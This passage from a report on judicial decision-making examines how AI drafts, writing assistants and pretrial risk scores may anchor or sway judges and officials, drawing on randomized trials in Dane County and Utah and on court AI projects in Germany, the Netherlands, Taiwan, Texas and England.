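where *σ*ⱼ is the typical size of the judge's error and *σ*ₐ that of the advice. If both are typically off by six months, the best weight is 0.5, and averaging the two reduces the typical error to about 4.2 months. If the draft is typically off by twelve months, its weight should fall to 0.2. A throw of the dice contains no information about the case, so its weight should be zero. Laboratory studies usually find that people give another person's advice too little weight, even when an equal split would make them more accurate.

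The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for an AI draft. A judge and a tool that read the same misleading expert report may make the same mistake, and their agreement would then give false reassurance. The judge also cannot look up the correct sentence, so cannot calculate how reliable the draft is.

Even where the statistics favour a compromise, a judge could not legally justify a sentence as "halfway between my figure and the tool's". The same move from 24 to 30 months would be unobjectionable if the draft had pointed to an earlier conviction that the judge had missed and then found in the file. A weight of 0.5 measures only how far the judge moved. To find out why, researchers would have to give other judges the same draft with a different number.

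### Writing with an assistant that takes a side

Most of a draft decision is text, and the closest experiments on text come from outside the law. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used a GPT-3-based assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest continuations favouring one side. People who wrote with the assistant were more likely to argue for its side, and the opinions they reported in a later survey shifted in the same direction.

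*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, a follow-up by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, describes two experiments on 2,582 people, with topics including the death penalty and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. The shift was no smaller among participants who were warned about possible bias beforehand or told about it afterwards. New information in the suggestions did not fully explain the shift, so writing with them seems to have contributed.

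None of these participants were sampled as judges, and an opinion on fracking differs from a finding about a witness. Judges have a file to check, must listen to both sides, and may hold firmer views by the time they write. But the experiments do raise a difficulty for decision-first use. Suppose a judge has decided that the garage hid the accident damage and is writing the reasons with an assistant that completes sentences. After "The mechanic's evidence was", it might suggest "inconsistent and evasive". The judge had found the mechanic mistaken about one date, but accepts the phrase because it supports the result, and may come to remember the witness that way. One of the grounds for the judge's own decision would then have come from the assistant.

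On this evidence, a general notice that AI output may be biased looks like a weak safeguard, because it does not identify which sentence the judge should distrust.

### Summaries and highlighting for law students

Tools that only help with reading could avoid some of this influence. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested two such tools on 206 law students from nine US law schools. Each student read three complaints, the documents in which plaintiffs set out their claims, and answered detailed questions about them. The researchers randomly gave students a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the text, both or neither. A commercial model produced the summaries and the highlighting, with darker shading on the words that had most influenced its summary.

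Students without AI took 1,338 seconds on average, while those with highlighting alone took 941, or 29.7 percent less. Summaries alone saved no measurable time. Students with both aids were slower than those with highlighting alone, though the evidence for this difference is weak. Average accuracy was between 85 and 88 percent in every group.

The students also rated whether the plaintiff should win on the merits. A good reading aid should leave that rating unchanged. Nielsen and colleagues found no shift from either form of assistance, even though the summaries stated the plaintiff's allegations as facts, such as "Defendant discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race".

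Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to a judge's draft. Every student had the full complaint on screen, and the complaint itself gave only the plaintiff's side, so a one-sided summary added little. Each group had roughly fifty students, too few to rule out a small shift. The students had no deadline, unlike a judge with a full caseload. Most importantly, the researchers used only summaries that two lawyers had both judged ready for publication, a standard that 58 of 100 sampled summaries met. The experiment therefore leaves open whether students would have noticed a wrong summary.

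The result for highlighting is still encouraging, because highlighting directs readers to the original words, while a summary makes it easy to skip them. In a companion analysis of the same participants, students divided their time between the parts of a complaint in the same proportions with or without highlighting. Thomson Reuters supplied the tool and employed two of the paper's authors, but the university paid for the experiment and had a contract guaranteeing its academic freedom.

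### Distrust of text with an AI label

Judges could also make the opposite error and reject something correct because a machine wrote it. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024) studied 33 lawyers and 42 law students in Czechia. Each participant rated two acknowledgements of debt, of about 200 and 250 words. People had written both, and both met the legal requirements. The researchers labelled one as AI-generated and the other as human-crafted, and swapped the labels for half the participants.

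On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the documents' correctness at an average of 4.69 when they were labeled as human-written and 4.21 when they were labeled as AI-generated. Of the participants, 35 rated the supposedly human document as more correct, 7 rated the supposed AI document as more correct, and 33 rated them equally. The lawyers seemed less affected by the label than the students, but the difference was not statistically significant.

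The labels may have exaggerated the effect. They appeared in colour at the top and bottom of every page, and the survey asked participants to compare the AI document with the human one, which encouraged them to look for a difference. A one-page debt form is also very different from a judgment. Even so, participants gave valid legal text lower ratings because it was wrongly labelled as AI-written. Harasta and colleagues worry that a judge might reject a well-founded claim because the complaint looks machine-written. A judge could also dismiss a tool's correct warning that a provision is no longer in force.

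The dice experiment gives little reason to expect that distrusting a draft protects a judge from anchoring on it. Most of those junior lawyers called the number irrelevant, but it still moved the group's sentences. A judge who distrusts AI might discard a draft's sound legal point and still award damages close to its figure.

### What happens when the reader is a judge

The experiments with judges used numbers, while AI-generated text was tested on law students or members of the public. A large randomized trial in Pakistan did give judges an AI assistant, but it mainly measured speed and the quality of the text. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, still see "substantial gaps" in what researchers know about how judges respond to AI advice. Their review covers risk scores, which have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and excludes tools that generate documents.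 A risk score estimates the chance of reoffending but doesn't propose a sentence length, so it may anchor a judge's sentence less than a draft would.

To test whether a draft affects the outcome, researchers would need a realistic case file and two equally competent drafts, one in favor of each party. They would give each judge one of the drafts or none, at random, and compare how often each party wins. They could also ask some judges for a provisional view first, to see whether committing to an answer makes them less likely to be swayed by the draft. The other judges would not be asked, because the question itself might change how they read the draft.

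In everyday work, a drafting tool could record the judge's provisional view at the start and show it again later, as Dominguez Braswell (2026) proposes in *Invisible Judgments*. She is a US magistrate judge and wrote the essay for the research institute of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI. She argues that current tools choose the chronology, the framing and the leading authorities within seconds and then present a polished answer, so the judge never sees those choices made. With the provisional view on record, a judge who had moved from 24 months to 30 could at least ask what in the file justified the extra six.

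Dominguez Braswell concedes that a badly designed prompt could reinforce a judge's first instinct instead of challenging it, and she wants designers to test such features before anyone relies on them. The stored inclinations would also record the judge's private deliberations, so she thinks they need the same protection as a judge's notes and draft opinions. She also thinks nobody should mine them to build profiles of how judges decide.

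## Risk scores used by judges and officials

Most of the anchoring experiments gave judges invented cases. The best evidence from real cases concerns risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again or to miss a court date. American judges have used them for decades in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. In two places, researchers showed judges the score in a random half of cases and withheld it in the rest. A score is much simpler than a draft decision, but these trials can distinguish a judge who follows a recommendation from one who would have made the same decision without it.

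### How a judge receives a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), used in dozens of American jurisdictions, scores defendants on nine facts: their age and eight items of criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. It does not use race or gender. The weight of each fact comes from data on past cases (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). The weighted facts produce two grades from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for new violence. Local rules then turn these into a recommendation, such as release or cash bail. The judge gets a printout with the grades, the facts behind them and the recommendation.

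Risk scores are moderately accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who was arrested again had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who was not. A coin toss would get 50 percent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review in which six pretrial tools, including the PSA, got between 64 and 73 percent.

### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomized trial of the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff calculated the score for every eligible case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group. The judge then chose between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers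 sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record.

The published analyses use interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. They are separate from the final report, which Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarised for the county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. According to a later paper by Raji and Liu, the interim data come from a single judge, so they cannot show how much judges differ.

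The judge gave signature bonds to 705 of the 943 defendants whose Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score was withheld, and to 705 of the 948 whose score was provided. Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions.

The totals do not show two shifts in the judge's decisions that nearly cancelled out. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) lists the judge's decisions beside the recommendations, including those the judge never saw. Where the recommendation was cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43 percent of cases without the score and 52 percent with it. Where the recommendation was a signature bond, the judge still imposed cash bail in 15 percent of cases without the score and 11 percent with it. A trial of AI drafts that counted only how often claimants win could miss the same kind of effect, because drafts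 might move some cases towards the claimant and as many towards the defendant.

It is harder to establish whether the decisions got better. Researchers can see whether someone released on a signature bond is arrested again, but not whether someone given cash bail would have been arrested again on a signature bond. Randomization partly solves this problem because about the same share of people in each group, with and without the score, would have avoided rearrest on a signature bond. If the judge correctly releases more of these people with the score, the judge must be setting unnecessary bail for fewer of them. Using this reasoning, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate.

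They also estimated that replacing the judge with the PSA's recommendations would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. The same was true of Llama 3, a 2024 language model, when they gave it the same facts about each defendant and asked it for a decision. On this evidence, the judge had good reason to disagree with the score fairly often.

Dane County planned to print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*), without waiting for the trial's final results. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the results four years later, according to its *2024 Year in Review*.

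### Agreement is not deference

In the table by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge in this trial agreed with the score's recommendation 75.5 percent of the time when shown the score and 70 percent of the time when not shown it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time, but that figure is the rate of agreement without the score, so it does not measure deference to it.

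The high starting figure is unsurprising. A judge who sees a long list of convictions and missed court dates will tend to set cash bail, and the PSA is calculated from the same list, so the two would often agree even if the judge never saw the score. Only the extra 5.6 percentage points can be an effect of showing the score, and with a standard error of 2.0 points, the true effect could plausibly be between about 2 and 10 points.

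A simple model by Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, makes the distinction exact. Each judge has a default decision, the one the judge would make alone. If the recommendation matches it, the score changes nothing. If the two differ, the judge switches to the recommendation with probability *J*. Writing *a*₀ for the rate of agreement without the score and *a*₁ for the rate with it,

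*a*₁ = *a*₀ + *J*(1 − *a*₀), so *J* = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀)

For Dane County, this gives (0.755 − 0.699) / (1 − 0.699), or about 0.19. The judge followed the recommendation in roughly one in five of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. The model assumes that judges never react against a recommendation. If the judge sometimes did, the 19 percent is a net figure, after subtracting those cases.

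Not every such switch is over-reliance, because the judge may have been wrong and the recommendation right. The error rate did not change, so good and bad switches roughly balanced out, but some may still have been bad.

A second trial, in four Utah counties, shows that agreement rates can be misleading. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes 9,855 first arrests in which chance determined whether the judge saw the PSA. The judges decided online, without a hearing, from the charges, a police affidavit of a paragraph or two, and any criminal record they chose to look up.

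Utah's judges were harsher than the recommendations, whereas the judge in Dane County was more lenient. Without the score, Utah's judges set cash bail despite a recommendation of release in 52.7 percent of all cases, compared with 46.1 percent with the score. The share of defendants released without cash bail rose from 18.3 to 23.6 percent, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance in a trial of this size.

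The published percentages also allow a comparison with Dane County:

| | Agreement without the score | Agreement with the score | Change | Share of disagreements that switched (*J*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 70% | 76% | 6 points | 19% |
| Utah | 42% | 48% | 6 points | 10% |

Showing the score raised agreement with it by about the same amount in Wisconsin and Utah. Most of the gap between the two places existed before anyone saw a score, so a reader who saw only the second column would wrongly conclude that the Wisconsin judge deferred to the score and the Utah judges mostly ignored it.

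Judges in Utah, who had no hearing and little to read, did not defer to the tool more often than the judge in Dane County. This result does not support the fear that judges who work only from papers will simply adopt the tool's recommendation. However, the two places differ in too many other ways to settle whether a hearing protects judges from the tool's influence by giving them information of their own.

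### Workload, trust and time

Raji and Liu argue that a judge's *J* can change with the conditions of use, and they model three influences on it.

The effect of a risk score may depend on how often a judge sees one. A judge who sees a score in every case may make it part of a routine, while a judge who sees it only occasionally may ignore it to stay consistent. Suppose *J* is 0.1 plus 0.4 times the share of cases in which the judge sees a score. *J* would be 0.3 in a trial that shows the score in half the cases and 0.5 once the court uses it in every case, so the trial would underestimate the effect.

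The model represents workload by the number of high-risk scores. Judges can act on only so many, so they rely on the tool less as it flags more people. Raji and Liu acknowledge that the evidence is mixed and that people short of time might instead rely on a tool more, which would be more worrying for an overloaded court.

Judges trust a tool less as they see it make mistakes, but they see only the mistakes that come to light. A judge who follows a high-risk score and keeps someone in jail never learns whether that person would have caused trouble, whereas a released defendant who is arrested again may be in the news. Judges may therefore learn when a tool was too lenient but hardly ever when it was too severe.

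Raji and Liu ran simulations with the Dane County data to see how much this could matter. Varying how often each simulated judge saw the score changed the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. These results depend on the simulations' assumptions, so they show how misleading a trial could be but don't measure any error in the Dane County trial.

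The influence of risk scores has tended to fade. Kentucky made a pretrial score mandatory in 2011 and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the default by giving a reason, and they often did. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that bail decisions changed markedly at first, but releases rose only slightly and judges gradually returned to their old habits.

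Virginia introduced a score at sentencing in 2003 to identify people whom courts could safely keep out of prison. A 2024 study of it by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, also found that judges often overrode the score and that its influence shrank over time. Travis County, Texas, the most recent example, introduced a score overnight. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) reports 8.5 percent less pretrial detention after the change, but the effect did not last beyond two months.

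Judges who saw a score day after day came to rely on it less, the opposite of what the exposure model predicts. They may have lost trust in it, or the attention that any new policy gets may have faded.

### What judges do with their freedom to disagree

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk scores have modest effects. They also see no evidence of over-reliance, based largely on the unchanged error rate in the Dane County trial, which they describe as the first field trial of its kind, and on overrides of the scores elsewhere. The Utah results now show a measurable but still modest effect on decisions. The older evidence is weaker. In a review of 22 observational studies that they cite, risk scores were associated with somewhat less incarceration, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

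Frequent overrides show that judges keep their own view, but that view may be wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose results Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, built a more advanced algorithm than the PSA and compared its predictions with judges' bail decisions. The judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor crimes and detaining low-risk people accused of serious ones. In simulations, following the algorithm would have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime.

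Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. Both groups used information from outside the score, but only the first group chose information that mattered. The sample is small, so these findings are tentative.

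Judges can also override these tools unequally. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Alex Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to reject the lenient default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar moderate-risk white defendants. In Virginia, judges departed from the recommendation in favour of younger, married or employed defendants, and gave Black defendants longer sentences. A court could therefore treat two people differently even if its tool treats them alike, because its judges follow the tool for one and not for the other.

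### Officials and selective adherence

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for people's tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype about a group and discount it when it does not. Automation bias, by contrast, does not depend on whom the case concerns. An official could show selective adherence while rejecting most of a tool's recommendations, so an average override rate would not reveal it.

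*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. They tested whether people defer too much to algorithms, and whether people are more likely to follow an algorithm's advice when it matches their stereotypes. Participants made a decision about renewing teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of how well each teacher would perform and other evidence that cast doubt on the prediction. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

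The first experiment, with 605 people, found no automation bias, as participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, found the same and also varied whether the teacher who received the negative prediction belonged to an ethnic minority. Participants followed the negative prediction more readily when it matched the ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

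The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They showed no automation bias either, and this time there was no sign of selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the timing made the difference. The public had recently learned that the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Civil servants who had just followed that scandal were probably on their guard. The experiment does not show whether they would have been as careful a few years earlier, or would be now.

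The test for automation bias compares advice from a machine with the same advice from a person, so it would not detect people who follow both too readily. This matters for judges because the usual defence of AI drafts is that judges already work from clerks' drafts. If judges treat the two alike, an AI draft has no extra influence on them, but it still has whatever influence a clerk's draft has.

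### Rare overrides in Poland and Catalonia

Administrative records seem to support a different conclusion from the Dutch experiments. From 2014, Polish job centres put unemployed people into one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk asked questions, a computer calculated the profile, and the clerk could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed it in fewer than 1% of cases. It attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis, and the government abolished the system the following year.

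Since 2009, prison staff in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as violent reoffending. Its results inform decisions on prison leave and parole. According to press reports in 2021, staff disagreed with the tool in about 3 percent of cases.

These figures seem to be strong evidence of deference, but not proof, because nobody recorded what the clerks and prison staff would have decided alone. The 70 percent figure has the same gap. The judge in Dane County, by comparison, departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of cases even after seeing it. If a Polish clerk would have chosen the computer's profile 99 times out of 100 anyway, the low override rate would reflect agreement rather than deference. That is hard to believe when clerks are sorting real people into three profiles, but the records cannot rule it out.

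Officials may also influence the result before the computer produces it. RisCanvi relies partly on assessments by prison professionals, and Polish clerks entered answers from their interviews. An official who disliked the likely result could lean towards a different answer to a question, and the records would show no override.

The largest difference may be what happens when the human does nothing. In Poland, the computer's profile stood unless the clerk took the extra step of changing it. A bail judge has to issue an order in every case, and setting cash bail takes about as much effort as ordering release. Judges are also independent, while a clerk who overrides the system may have to explain this to a supervisor. Under Kentucky's law, release was the default and judges were supposed to justify departures, but they still departed from it often. This suggests that a default alone does not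 make judges comply, and that independence, confidence or habit matters a good deal.

The trials measured a change in judges' decisions, whereas the administrative records count officials' formal corrections. The results therefore do not show that judges resist machines and officials submit to them. A fair comparison would require a job centre or a prison service to withhold the computer's result at random, as Dane County and Utah did.

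### From a score to a draft

A judge who uses an AI draft is as independent as judges in bail cases but works in conditions closer to those of the Polish clerks, because the text is already written and stands unless someone changes it. A judge can reject a bail recommendation by making a different entry on a form, but rejecting a draft that dismisses the claim against the garage means writing new findings about the mechanic, new legal reasons and a new order. The frequent overrides in bail cases are therefore weak evidence that judges would reject bad drafts as often.

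A draft can influence more of a judge's decision than a risk score can. A Public Safety Assessment (PSA) printout contains no account of the arrest and no reason to disbelieve a witness, so a judge who follows it must still find the grounds for the decision elsewhere, whereas a draft supplies them. A judge could reach the same outcome they would have reached alone but adopt a description of the evidence that they would never have written. Comparing outcomes would not reveal this influence.

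Researchers can eventually check a risk score against whether a released defendant returned to court. They can't check an AI-drafted judgment this way, because no later event shows whether, for example, a garage really concealed damage. An appeal provides a partial check, but only if someone appeals, and the appeal court may accept the same slanted account of the facts.

The method for measuring deference to risk scores also works for AI drafts. It calculates *J*, the share of disagreements in which judges give way to the draft. A court might report that its judges accept the outcome in 95 percent of AI drafts. If the same judges would have reached that outcome alone in 94 percent of cases, *J* is 0.01/0.06, or about 0.17, and the drafts change few decisions. If they would have reached it alone in only 70 percent, *J* is 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83, and the judges give way in five out of six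 disagreements. Because the acceptance rate is the same in both scenarios, measuring deference also requires data from cases decided without a draft.

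## Drafting before or after the judge decides in Germany, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Texas

Courts that use AI to write judgments seldom know what their judges would have decided without it. The *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), finds that countries have no systematic way to collect data on the impact of these tools. Of the 51 tools that the commission added to its public database in 2025, 33 are classed as decision support, which covers summaries and calculations as well as drafting.

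Without such data, the order of work gives the best indication of how far a draft could influence a judge. An outcome that the judge settled before any text existed cannot have come from the text. Judges in five places have arranged the work differently:

| Place | Input | Output | Who chooses the outcome | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt (Frauke) | Pleadings in flight claims | Case data and text blocks | The judge, before selecting text blocks | Tested; current use unclear |
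| Rotterdam | Prompts without private data | Reasons for a criminal sentence | The judges | Trial over; Dutch policy bars such use |
| Taiwan | Indictment, plus the judge's entries on plea and law | Full draft ruling | The judge, partly after seeing the draft | Unclear |
| Texas (Rodriguez) | About 1,000 trial documents and a prompt | Findings of fact | The judge, who had already ruled | Finished experiment |
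| England (Birss) | Finished judgment | Possible inconsistencies and unclear passages | The judge, before using the tool | In use in May 2026 |

### Text blocks for flight claims in Frankfurt

Frankfurt has Germany's busiest airport, and its local court hears thousands of claims a year from passengers whose flights were late or cancelled. Courts in other airport cities also receive many of these claims. The local court in Cologne had 37,300, according to a parliamentary question published by the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia (Landtag NRW). Many of the claims differ only in the flight, the length of the delay and the airline's explanation, so a judge can reuse most of an earlier judgment.

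IBM and the justice ministry of Hesse developed Frauke to speed up this work. The name stands for *Frankfurter Urteils-Konfigurator Elektronisch*, roughly "Frankfurt electronic judgment configurator". Frauke searches the pleadings for data such as the flight number and the length of the delay. It also offers text blocks from earlier judgments, and the judge selects those that fit the decision. For example, if the judge finds that a storm excuses the airline, Frauke can supply paragraphs the court has used in earlier storm cases. Reusing paragraphs lowers the risk of hallucinated precedents, but the judge still has to check that they fit the facts of the new case.

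The judge therefore chooses the outcome before the text, but Frauke searches for the facts before the judge makes either choice. In these cases a single fact can decide who wins. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice held that passengers can claim compensation if they arrive at least three hours late. In a later case, a flight to Cologne/Bonn touched down two hours and 58 minutes late and reached its parking position five minutes after that. The court ruled in 2014 that a flight arrives when at least one of its doors opens, so the delay was more than three hours.

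If a tool copied the touchdown time from the airline's pleading, it would give the judge a delay of less than three hours. The judge would then rule against the passenger, and choose the matching text blocks, based on a wrong number. To prevent this, the judge has to check the extracted times against the documents and notice when the two sides mean different things by "arrival".

It is unclear whether Frankfurt's judges still use Frauke. *Artificial intelligence in court*, heise online's overview of German projects in 2026, does not mention it, but describes Maki, a Lower Saxony project meant to help with mass claims and support the legal analysis of files. The overview also reports that AI has outperformed manual work in some routine tasks. This comparison is easiest to make for anonymising judgments, because someone can count the names the software missed. Hesse does not appear to have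 published a comparison of judgments written with and without Frauke.

### Reasons for a sentence in Rotterdam

In early 2025, judges at the Rotterdam district court used AI in one criminal case to help write the passage of the judgment that explains how the court arrived at the sentence. According to Advocatie, a Dutch news site for lawyers, the tool suggested a structure and wording, which the judges and a court lawyer reviewed and changed where necessary. The judges stressed that AI did not make or prepare any decision.

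They also kept all privacy-sensitive information out of the tool. This protected the defendant but probably limited what the tool could write. The reasons for a sentence usually cover the offender as well as the offence, including any debts, addiction or earlier convictions. Without these details, a language model cannot explain why this burglar should get twelve months rather than eight, although it can describe how burglary affects victims' sense of safety. The judges have to add the reasons specific to the offender themselves. They also have to check that the general paragraphs describe what they weighed, because a standard remark about the victims' fear may sound right even if nobody raised it at the hearing.

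The judges were enthusiastic about the efficiency and clear structure, but thought public AI tools had only limited use in court, partly because of data protection. They were considering a closed internal system instead. Their impressions come from taking part in a test on a single judgment. Advocatie gives no figures for the time saved, and the court does not appear to have published an evaluation.

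Dutch policy has since moved against this kind of use. In its AI strategy, *Verantwoord en innovatief* (2025), the Dutch judiciary (de Rechtspraak) foresees a large role for AI in analysing complex files and drafting judgments, but for now it excludes AI from the processes that EU law classes as high-risk, which include judicial decision-making. In May 2025 the manager of its AI programme, asked by staff whether they could use ChatGPT for a draft judgment, saw no responsible way to do so in the short term. An internal notice that July barred staff from using AI to draft a judgment or summarise a case file.

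In December 2025 the Dutch judiciary introduced its own chatbot, RechtspraakGPT, for work such as emails and policy papers, but staff may not use it on case files. In reply to a survey by the Consultative Council of European Judges, the Netherlands said that judges may not use AI in decision-making because no available system meets the EU's requirements (CCJE, *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire*, 2026). Beekhof and de Kluiver write in *AI en rechtspraak* (2026) that RechtspraakGPT will probably need at least another five years to meet them.

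The ban has also postponed some practical questions. In reply to a survey question about how courts protect judges from over-reliance on AI, the Dutch said they have no such measures because judges do not use AI for decisions.

### A full draft from the indictment in Taiwan

Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the country's courts, planned to go much further. In August 2023 it announced that generative AI would draft rulings in cases of fraud, money laundering and unsafe driving (including drunk driving). It wanted to add debt cases and civil claims over traffic accidents later. It said the system generates text from an indictment and instantly analyses the criminal facts and evidence in it. The draft covers the facts, the reasons and the conclusion.

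According to critics quoted by the Taipei Times that September, the judge first selects whether there is a plea deal and which laws apply, and the system then writes the draft. The judge therefore makes some of the decision before seeing the draft, especially if the defendant has admitted the offence. But a judge who has selected the provision on drunk driving has not yet formed a view on how dangerous the driving was or what sentence it deserves, so on those questions the draft comes before the decision.

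A further difficulty is that a draft built from the indictment would start from the prosecution's account of the case. The defence may dispute very little of that account in a drunk-driving case with a breath test and a confession. But a fraud case can depend on whether someone who lent out a bank account knew what it was for, and the prosecution will have written the indictment as if they did. The judge would have to check the draft against the evidence and also look for what the indictment left out, such as a message in which the defendant asked whether the transfers were legal.

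The Taiwan Bar Association, the Judicial Reform Foundation and other groups doubted that the system could analyse facts and evidence if it worked only from indictments and earlier judgments, without the case files. They also objected that the Judicial Yuan had not said which years the training documents came from, how an outside contractor had built the database, or who would be liable in a dispute. They wanted lawyers, prosecutors and others to be able to inspect the training data for bias.

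The groups' most important objection was that judges would issue the rulings but AI would generate the reasons for them, possibly with errors that users could not detect. They cited a Purdue University study as showing that 40 percent of people would miss errors in AI content. That figure appears to come from research on ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, so it is weak evidence of how well judges would spot errors in judgments.

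The Judicial Yuan replied that judges have the ultimate authority to determine the facts, apply the law and set the sentence. This makes clear who is responsible for a ruling, but a judge with the authority to change a draft can still leave a bad paragraph in it. The groups also worried that the system might not accurately record changes to the generated text. A reliable record would at least have shown how often judges rewrote the draft's account of the facts.

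It is unclear whether the tool went into regular use, and the Judicial Yuan does not appear to have published an evaluation of it.

### A judge's experiment on a Texas voting trial

Xavier Rodriguez, the federal judge who uses AI to build timelines, tested it on a case he knew thoroughly. Rodriguez's *Judging AI* (2025) describes a trial on two dozen provisions of a 2021 Texas election law. The trial had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. Rodriguez uploaded about a thousand documents to Merlin, a commercial tool for searching legal files. Merlin searches the documents for relevant passages, then passes them with the question to a language model that writes the answer.

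Rodriguez asked an intern and Merlin to summarise how curbside voting works in Texas. In curbside voting, an election worker brings the ballot to a voter who cannot easily enter the polling place. Merlin took seconds, while Rodriguez's clerks and interns took much longer on their summaries than the usual estimate of an hour per 25 pages. The comparison was uneven because the intern had to cover only one witness on one day, while Merlin drew on several witnesses.

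Rodriguez found the intern's summary more focused and more useful for pasting into an opinion. He used Merlin's as a starting point for finding evidence, since each statement linked to its source. Merlin's summary describes curbside voting as a standard practice that is about as secure as voting indoors, but omits the intern's point that the process may take upwards of 45 minutes. Both passages cite the record, and the difference may come from the choice of witnesses. Still, in a case about obstacles to voting, a judge who read only Merlin's summary could miss an obstacle.

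For the drafting test, Rodriguez waited until he had written his ruling on the issue in the traditional way and published it, and he kept that ruling out of the uploaded documents. The plaintiffs claimed that a ban on certain paid canvassing in the presence of a mail-in ballot violated free speech. Rodriguez asked Merlin, which was running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a legal opinion on this claim. The model wrote 1,685 summaries of the documents and used them to write a 12-page draft.

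Only two or three of the pages were relevant. The draft discussed other parts of the law and parties who had not challenged the canvassing ban, including some no longer in the case. It listed general ways an organisation can show that a law harms it enough to sue, but did not identify which plaintiffs had shown this for the ban. Rodriguez saw that the tool had struggled because the transcript seldom indicated which claim an answer supported. Lawyers had asked witnesses about their work with voters, not about legal theories.

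The parties disagreed about how strictly the court should review the ban. The draft applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, and so had he. But he suspected that the tool had applied it because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs than the state. If so, in another case the tool would favour whichever side could afford more lawyers. A judge who checked only whether the draft used the right test would have missed this problem.

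In his next, much more specific prompt, he asked only for findings of fact, named the parties and defined the terms. This time Merlin produced ten pages with what Rodriguez called "impressive results", including accurate examples of organisations that had cancelled events or stopped helping voters because of the law.

The better results came from a one-sided prompt. Rodriguez asked for examples of confusion about the ban and for findings "showing how" it had limited the plaintiffs' speech, but not for evidence that the ban was clear or had changed little. He acknowledges that he had to build judgments and assumptions into the prompt. That did no harm in an experiment on a case he had already decided, but he could not have used the resulting ten pages to check whether he had decided it correctly. For that, he would also have needed to give the tool the opposite instruction and compare the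 two sets of evidence.

In the article, Rodriguez says that he does not use generative AI to draft orders that he files, and that he "will not currently" do so. But in his interview with Wu, he described deciding first and then having the tool draft. His practice may have changed between the two accounts. Neither account compares his rulings with and without AI. The experiment covered only one case and used a model from 2024.

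### A check on finished judgments in England

Colin Birss, a judge of the Court of Appeal in England, uses AI even later. According to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026), he finishes writing a judgment and then uploads it to the judiciary's secure chatbot to check for inconsistencies. He said the chatbot is not always right but often finds places where he could be clearer. Clerks and judicial assistants can do the same job, but the chatbot does it in seconds. Birss knew of no judge who used AI to write entire judgments.

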